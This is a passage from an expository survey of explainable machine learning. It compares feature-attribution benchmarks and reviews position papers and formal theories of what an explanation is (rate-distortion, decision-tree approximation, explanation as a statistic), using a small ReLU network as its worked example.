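| RISE (random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, fixed windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE (rules from nearby inputs) | – | – | 0.784 |

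The gradient's near-perfect score in the table is weak evidence of its quality. The output change over a very small step is almost exactly the gradient times the step, so the benchmark compares the gradient with itself. The choice of definition also affects the scores on our small network. Occlusion's $(2, 1)$ gives reference shares of $2/3$ and $1/3$. Integrated gradients has the same shares, so its overlap is 1. The exact Shapley values have shares of $3/4$ and $1/4$, so their overlap is only $2/3 + 1/4 \approx 0.92$, even though they are calculated correctly.

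The ranking of methods also depends on the score used. On the silhouettes, LIME had the smallest overlap but scored highest (0.93) on a measure of how reliably relevant pixels rank above randomly chosen ones. The gradient scored 0.50 on that measure, no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's regions separate the bird from the background well but do not identify the parts that matter. KernelSHAP's low scores are hard to interpret, at least on the silhouettes, because it used only 25 samples per explanation there.

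Other recent benchmarks derive the correct answer from the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and assumes that networks with about 99% accuracy use the shapes. The hand-built network's creators had already found a trained network with 100% accuracy for which this kind of assumption was false. Baer's *xaitimesynth* (2026) provides software that adds a class-specific signal to a known stretch of a time series. A classifier might need only part of that stretch, and a correct attribution would then lose points for leaving out the rest.

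*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 features. Only five of them matter in its linear dataset, where a feature's reference importance is proportional to the absolute value of its weight times its distance from the average. For a linear model, this is the absolute value of the marginal Shapley value, so the benchmark uses one method's definition of importance. The weights come from the formula that generated the data, but the methods explain a network trained on those data, which may have learned something slightly different.

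### From synthetic data to real networks

A failure on synthetic data is more informative than a success. A method that gives wrong answers for one network with known contributions cannot be right for all networks of that kind. Zhang and colleagues designed their test to find such counterexamples. A success applies only to the networks, inputs and definition of importance that were tested. For example, their hand-built network has no attention layers, so it provides no direct evidence about language models.

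A method can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Feature salience* (2026) describes networks trained on three versions of an image task: one without watermarks, one with watermarks related to the class, and one with watermarks unrelated to it. The attributions behaved much like simple edge detectors and depended more on how conspicuous a watermark was than on what the network had learned about it. Watermarks also received much less attribution when bright pixels were encoded as small numbers instead of large ones. Methods that multiply by the input and use a baseline of zero would produce this effect.

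An edge detector can get a high score on a benchmark without access to the network if the relevant object is also the most conspicuous one. The benchmark can expose this only if its pictures also contain equally conspicuous objects that the network ignores.

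## What would a rigorous theory of explanation have to contain?

A benchmark can test a method only against a definition of importance that somebody has already chosen, and researchers have chosen many. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before agreeing on goals and tests. They call for work on four foundations:

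- Definitions state what an explanation is for and what it must guarantee.
- Properties, such as faithfulness or robustness, need precise formulas and a reason why they matter for the task.
- Evaluations should measure whether an explanation helps people do a specific task.
- Applications should specify who can act on an explanation, and what they can change.

Their example of a good definition is the counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. Anyone can check whether a proposed change alters the prediction and look for a smaller one. No comparable check exists for a feature's share of an output.

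A property of explanations is harder to define precisely than to name. Chen, Subhash and colleagues collected several formulas for robustness in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*. One takes the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$ of the input, and another divides each change by the distance moved before taking the maximum. Suppose we explain the small network by its gradient at an active input less than $r$ from the border. Across the border the gradient jumps from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$, a change of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. As the input approaches the border, the first measure stays at 2.24 while the second grows without limit.

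### How strong is the evidence?

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They date the papers to 2023 and 2024, although their results include one conference from 2025. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness, 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, and 11% included a user study.

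They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Errors at that rate would hardly change the conclusion that most papers propose methods, but they matter for the rarer answers. If the language model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without a formal definition, it would report that about 11% of papers had one even if almost none did. The question was also narrow, since a paper could define one kind of attribution exactly without defining explainability in general. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that explain existing models, but the language model classified half of the papers as primarily about models that are interpretable by design.

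They also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, and excluded nine who had used only interpretable models. Of the remaining 34, most of whom worked at universities, 15 (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Feature attribution was the most common approach, but its 24 users named 16 different techniques. More respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

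The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 34 people would give a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 61% around the 44.1% figure. Three of the nine excluded respondents also said they did not know how to check quality, so the difficulty may not be specific to methods that explain existing models. Of the 34, 26 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond.

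### Do methods have to wait for theory?

They consider three objections to their programme. One is that many existing methods are broken, so researchers should discard them and look for better ones instead of building theory on them. They reply that foundations include the goals and tests for future methods as well as theorems about current ones. Another objection is that new methods can help practitioners now, while theory may take years. They answer that strong foundations would bring larger and more lasting gains, but they give no example from explainability to support this prediction.

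The most serious objection is that in deep learning, methods came first and the theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep-learning researchers could see their progress because accuracy rose on shared benchmarks, whereas explainability has no such signal. This difference is real, but it is a better argument for a shared measure of success than for theory. In a blog post about the paper, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that became the common measure of progress in computer vision. He also concedes that the team's own papers do not necessarily meet their criteria.

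Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, doubt that a benchmark can settle what an explanation means. Nobody would choose between the mean and the median by scoring both on a set of distributions, because they measure different things. ImageNet worked as a benchmark because people largely agreed on what was in the pictures. People would have to agree on what an attribution should measure before they could build a benchmark for it, and that requires a definition.

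### Explanation as compression

Moshkovitz and colleagues leave the definition of an explanation as an open problem. Gitta Kutyniok's group had already proposed one based on data compression. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, look for the fewest features that keep the output nearly constant when the others vary at random. For a set $S$ of features to keep, let $y$ equal the input $x$ on $S$ and take its other values from a reference distribution $\mathcal V$. The distortion and the rate are

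$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(f(x) - f(y)\bigr)^2\Bigr], \qquad R(\varepsilon) = \min\{|S| : D(S) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Suppose each feature of the small network is 0 or 1 with equal chance. At $(1,1)$, the distortion is $9/8$ if we keep nothing, $1/4$ if we keep $x_1$, $1$ if we keep $x_2$ and $0$ if we keep both. A tolerance below $1/4$ requires both features, a tolerance of at least $1/4$ but below $9/8$ requires one, and a tolerance of $9/8$ or more requires none. The paper assumes outputs between 0 and 1, but rescaling the network would only multiply these distortions by a constant.

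Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set of features within a factor $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Keeping all $d$ features is always within a factor of $d$, so in the worst case efficient algorithms can guarantee little more than that. The theorem covers yes-or-no classifiers with uniformly random binary inputs, and moderately sized ReLU networks can represent the classifiers used in its proof.

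The proof builds a classifier that outputs 1 if a logical formula is true or if a long list of extra features are all 1. The input to be explained is all ones. Each variable of the formula is an AND of several input features, so it is almost always 0 unless those features are fixed at 1. If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing the relatively few features behind its true variables keeps the output at 1 with high probability. Otherwise, doing so requires fixing nearly all of the extra features. An algorithm that could reliably tell whether few or many features must be fixed would therefore decide whether the formula can be true, which is NP-hard.

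The definition leaves the reference distribution and the tolerance to the user. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) also allows different distortion measures and descriptions of the input, and *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions extensions with distributions better adapted to the data. A value function requires the same choices. The definition doesn't divide credit among features, and the smallest set need not be unique. If any one of ten binary features is enough for a score of 1, there are ten smallest sets at a tolerance of 0. At a tolerance of 0.001, the smallest set is empty, because a random input almost always contains at least one of the features.

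### Explanation as a small decision tree

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means to explain a whole classifier $c$ instead of one output. The explanation is a decision tree $T$ built from a class $\mathcal H$ of simple tests, such as whether a feature exceeds a threshold. Its error is the probability that $T(x) \ne c(x)$ when the input $x$ is drawn from a distribution $P$.

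The classifier is approximable if, for every distribution and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite tree has error at most $\varepsilon$. It is interpretable if the same function of $\varepsilon$ also bounds the required tree depth for every distribution. The bound only has to hold for small enough $\varepsilon$, and how small can depend on the distribution.

Bressan and colleagues prove that there are only three cases when $\mathcal H$ has finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexibly its questions can divide a set of points. Either the classifier is not approximable, or it is approximable but not interpretable, or trees of one constant depth are enough for every distribution and every accuracy. In the third case, the required depth stays bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

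The proof has two cases, depending on whether trees of some fixed depth can beat guessing by a fixed margin under every distribution. If they can, then for any finite sample, the minimax theorem from game theory gives a collection of such trees whose majority vote is correct on the whole sample. A limited number of these trees suffices, and stacking them produces one tree whose depth does not depend on $\varepsilon$. If no fixed depth works, one can mix the distributions on which each depth fails into a single distribution for which the required depth is unbounded.

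The small network can fall into either of the last two cases. If the bank approves scores above 0.5, approval means $2x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$. A tree whose questions can use weighted sums of features needs only one question. If each question concerns a single feature, the classifier is approximable but not interpretable, because the data could consist of many pairs of points along the sloping border, with the two points of each pair barely on opposite sides. If the pairs are tight and far enough apart, each question separates at most one pair, and the tree misclassifies one point of every pair it fails to separate. As pairs are added, the error of any tree of fixed depth approaches one half. But if the features can only be 0 or 1, approval depends on $x_1$ alone, and one question about it is enough.

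Whether a single ReLU unit is interpretable therefore depends on which questions and inputs are permitted. The theory doesn't specify these or how deep a tree people can follow, and a constant depth may still be enormous. Bressan and colleagues also don't address how hard it is to find the trees. For question classes of infinite VC dimension, they prove that the depth of an interpretable classifier grows at most logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$, but they don't know whether it has to grow at all.

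### Explanation as a statistic

Bordt and colleagues start from a much broader definition. A statistic of a function is any rule that takes a function, a distribution of inputs and one input, and returns $k$ numbers:

$$(f,\, P,\, x) \;\longmapsto\; (s_1, \dots, s_k).$$

SHAP values, gradients, error rates and fairness measures are all statistics, as is a rule that always returns zero. The second condition, that the statistic has an interpretation, is harder to meet. It has one if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear.

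Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to argue for an interpretation. In a convergence argument, different attempts to formalise a concept turn out to be equivalent, as happened with computability. In an argument by derivation, one lists the properties that any formalisation should have and proves that only one candidate has them. Attribution methods do not converge, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods lack an interpretation. This conclusion is too strong for some methods, such as the gradient, which clearly formalises the effect of a small change even if other methods measure something else. Shapley's theorem is an argument by derivation, but so are the theorems for integrated gradients, and the two methods give different attributions. A derivation therefore establishes an interpretation only for people who accept that its axioms describe what they want to know.

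Bordt and colleagues prove no theorem about their definition, but *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which Bordt and von Luxburg co-wrote with others, makes part of the idea precise. A user knows that the model belongs to some class and sees its output at $x_0$. The explanation is informative if it rules out behaviour on other inputs that this knowledge leaves possible. Formally, for a large enough random sample of inputs, there must be a positive probability that the models consistent with the explanation can produce fewer patterns of outputs on the sample than the models consistent with the output at $x_0$ alone.

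The paper proves that marginal SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of bounded depth. The SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can enclose each sampled input in a tiny region that contains no inputs of this kind, and return any output there while keeping the SHAP values unchanged. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it can't enclose every sampled input in its own region once the sample is large enough.

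The negative result holds even for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, where each SHAP value is the feature's own term minus its average. The values still correctly describe averages, but outputs at finitely many points cannot contradict a statement about an average if the function can take any values between those points. By contrast, a rule that guarantees the class of every input in a box is informative for trees of any depth, which supports the logic-based programme. Allowing even rare exceptions makes the rule uninformative for trees of unlimited depth.

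In another position paper, *Position*, Karimi (2026) rejects the premise that explanations lack a ground truth. He takes the ground truth to be the causal model of the relevant system and proves that knowing this model completely is enough to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions. But he defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the theorem adds little to the definition. For the small network, the complete causal model of the computation is its formula, which does not determine how to divide the output of 2.

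### Two plans for attribution theory

Deng and colleagues organise the theory of attribution around unification, rationale and evaluation. Unification means writing methods in common formulas, starting with seven families. It comes first because a proof about a formula then covers a whole family of methods. A rationale is an explanation of why a method should work, such as interpreting occlusion as an individual causal effect. A good rationale also counts as evidence that the method is faithful. Evaluation means proving whether methods satisfy stated principles.

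Sarpong and Commey treat each attribution as the result of five choices: the value function, the reference input or distribution, the path, the perturbation distribution (which altered inputs to consider) and the conservation rule (what quantity to pass back through the layers). They hold that every attribution method makes assumptions, so researchers should report these choices along with the attribution scores.

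The plans differ over whether there is a single correct attribution. Deng and colleagues explicitly assume that only one attribution is truly faithful, so they infer from the disagreement among methods that some must be unfaithful. The small network gives little support to that assumption. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value fit a common formula, have axiomatic rationales and satisfy completeness, but nothing in the plan determines how to divide the unit of output that the features produce jointly.

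Sarpong and Commey consider disagreement informative only between methods that share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. But if the five choices determine the attribution, as they also say, methods that share all five can differ only through computational error. Their protocol for investigating disagreements is less strict. It compares the output, features, value function, baseline and approximation error, but not the path. Under that protocol, the two methods disagree substantively on the small network.

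### The checklist applied to the small network

Sarpong and Commey turn their plan into a ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal rather than an established standard. A report on the two attributions at $(1,1)$ could read as follows:

| Item | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Score $\max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | Same |
| 2. Features and display | Two single features, signed values | Same |
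| 3. Baseline | $(0,0)$ | Same |
| 4. Value function or perturbations | Absent features take baseline values | Both features move from baseline to input |
| 5. Path or coalitions | Both orders, with equal weight | Straight line |
| 6. Axioms | Completeness, linearity, dummy; not symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy; not Shapley's symmetry axiom |
| 7. Computation | Exact, four evaluations | Exact integral |
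| 8. Sanity check: swap the weights | Changes to $(1/2,\, 3/2)$ | Changes to $(2/3,\, 4/3)$ |
| 9. Infidelity; largest change within distance 0.1 | 0.125; 0.21 | 0.139; 0.18 |
| 10. Known failure modes | Baseline dependence; $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ may be unrealistic | Baseline dependence; points on the line may be unrealistic |
| Attribution | $(3/2,\, 1/2)$ | $(4/3,\, 2/3)$ |

Swapping the weights takes the place of the usual test, which uses random weights. Infidelity in item 9 is the squared difference between the actual change in output and the change that the attributions predict, averaged equally over all four coalitions. Sarpong and Commey note that this measure depends on how one alters the input. Over the four coalitions, gradient times input has the highest infidelity, 0.25. With small independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each feature, its infidelity is zero, compared with about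 $0.50\,\sigma^2$ for the Shapley value and $0.56\,\sigma^2$ for integrated gradients. Reporting a metric without the alterations used to compute it would therefore defeat the purpose of the item.

The completed checklist lets a reader reproduce both attributions and trace their difference mainly to item 5, but it does not help the reader choose between them. Sarpong and Commey want readers to judge whether an attribution suits the user's question, but no item requires the researcher to state that question. This report on the small network also omits how each feature relates to the target, which Haufe and colleagues would want to know.

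The shorter checklist of Moshkovitz and colleagues starts with the missing item, a precise goal tied to a use and a user. It then requires claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that matches the goal, a concrete application and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. They list "axiomatic claims with no evidence" as a fault. Shapley's theorem has a proof that a program such as Lean can check, and no experiment can refute it. But a paper that recommends Shapley values to help loan officers find errors in a model should test whether they do help, because an experiment could refute that claim.

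### Explanations of a network's internal parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a network compute. Sarpong and Commey exclude it from their framework because it does not identify which features mattered for a single prediction or assign numbers to features.

Moshkovitz and colleagues apply their main criticism to methods that promise practical benefits, but not to research on a network's internal parts that aims at scientific understanding. The criticised methods include sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Researchers have no agreed definition of a concept, and must choose settings such as the degree of sparsity without clearly understanding how these affect the explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite findings that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering a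 model's behaviour.

Bordt and colleagues extend their view furthest when they count patterns of internal activity, and quantities computed from them, as statistics, and ask the same questions about what each one means. Their formal definition then needs a small change so that the statistic takes the network's parameters as its input instead of the function, because two networks can compute the same function with different internal parts. Bordt and colleagues also point out that SHAP applies one fixed statistic to every function, while mechanistic researchers usually search for a statistic that is informative about one particular network.

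Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability as successful, exact causal discovery on a network's computation graph, but adds that people cannot follow billions of low-level parts. He therefore calls for causal abstraction, which groups these parts into fewer variables that people can understand. Choosing the groups raises the problem of granularity again, now for the network's parts instead of its inputs.
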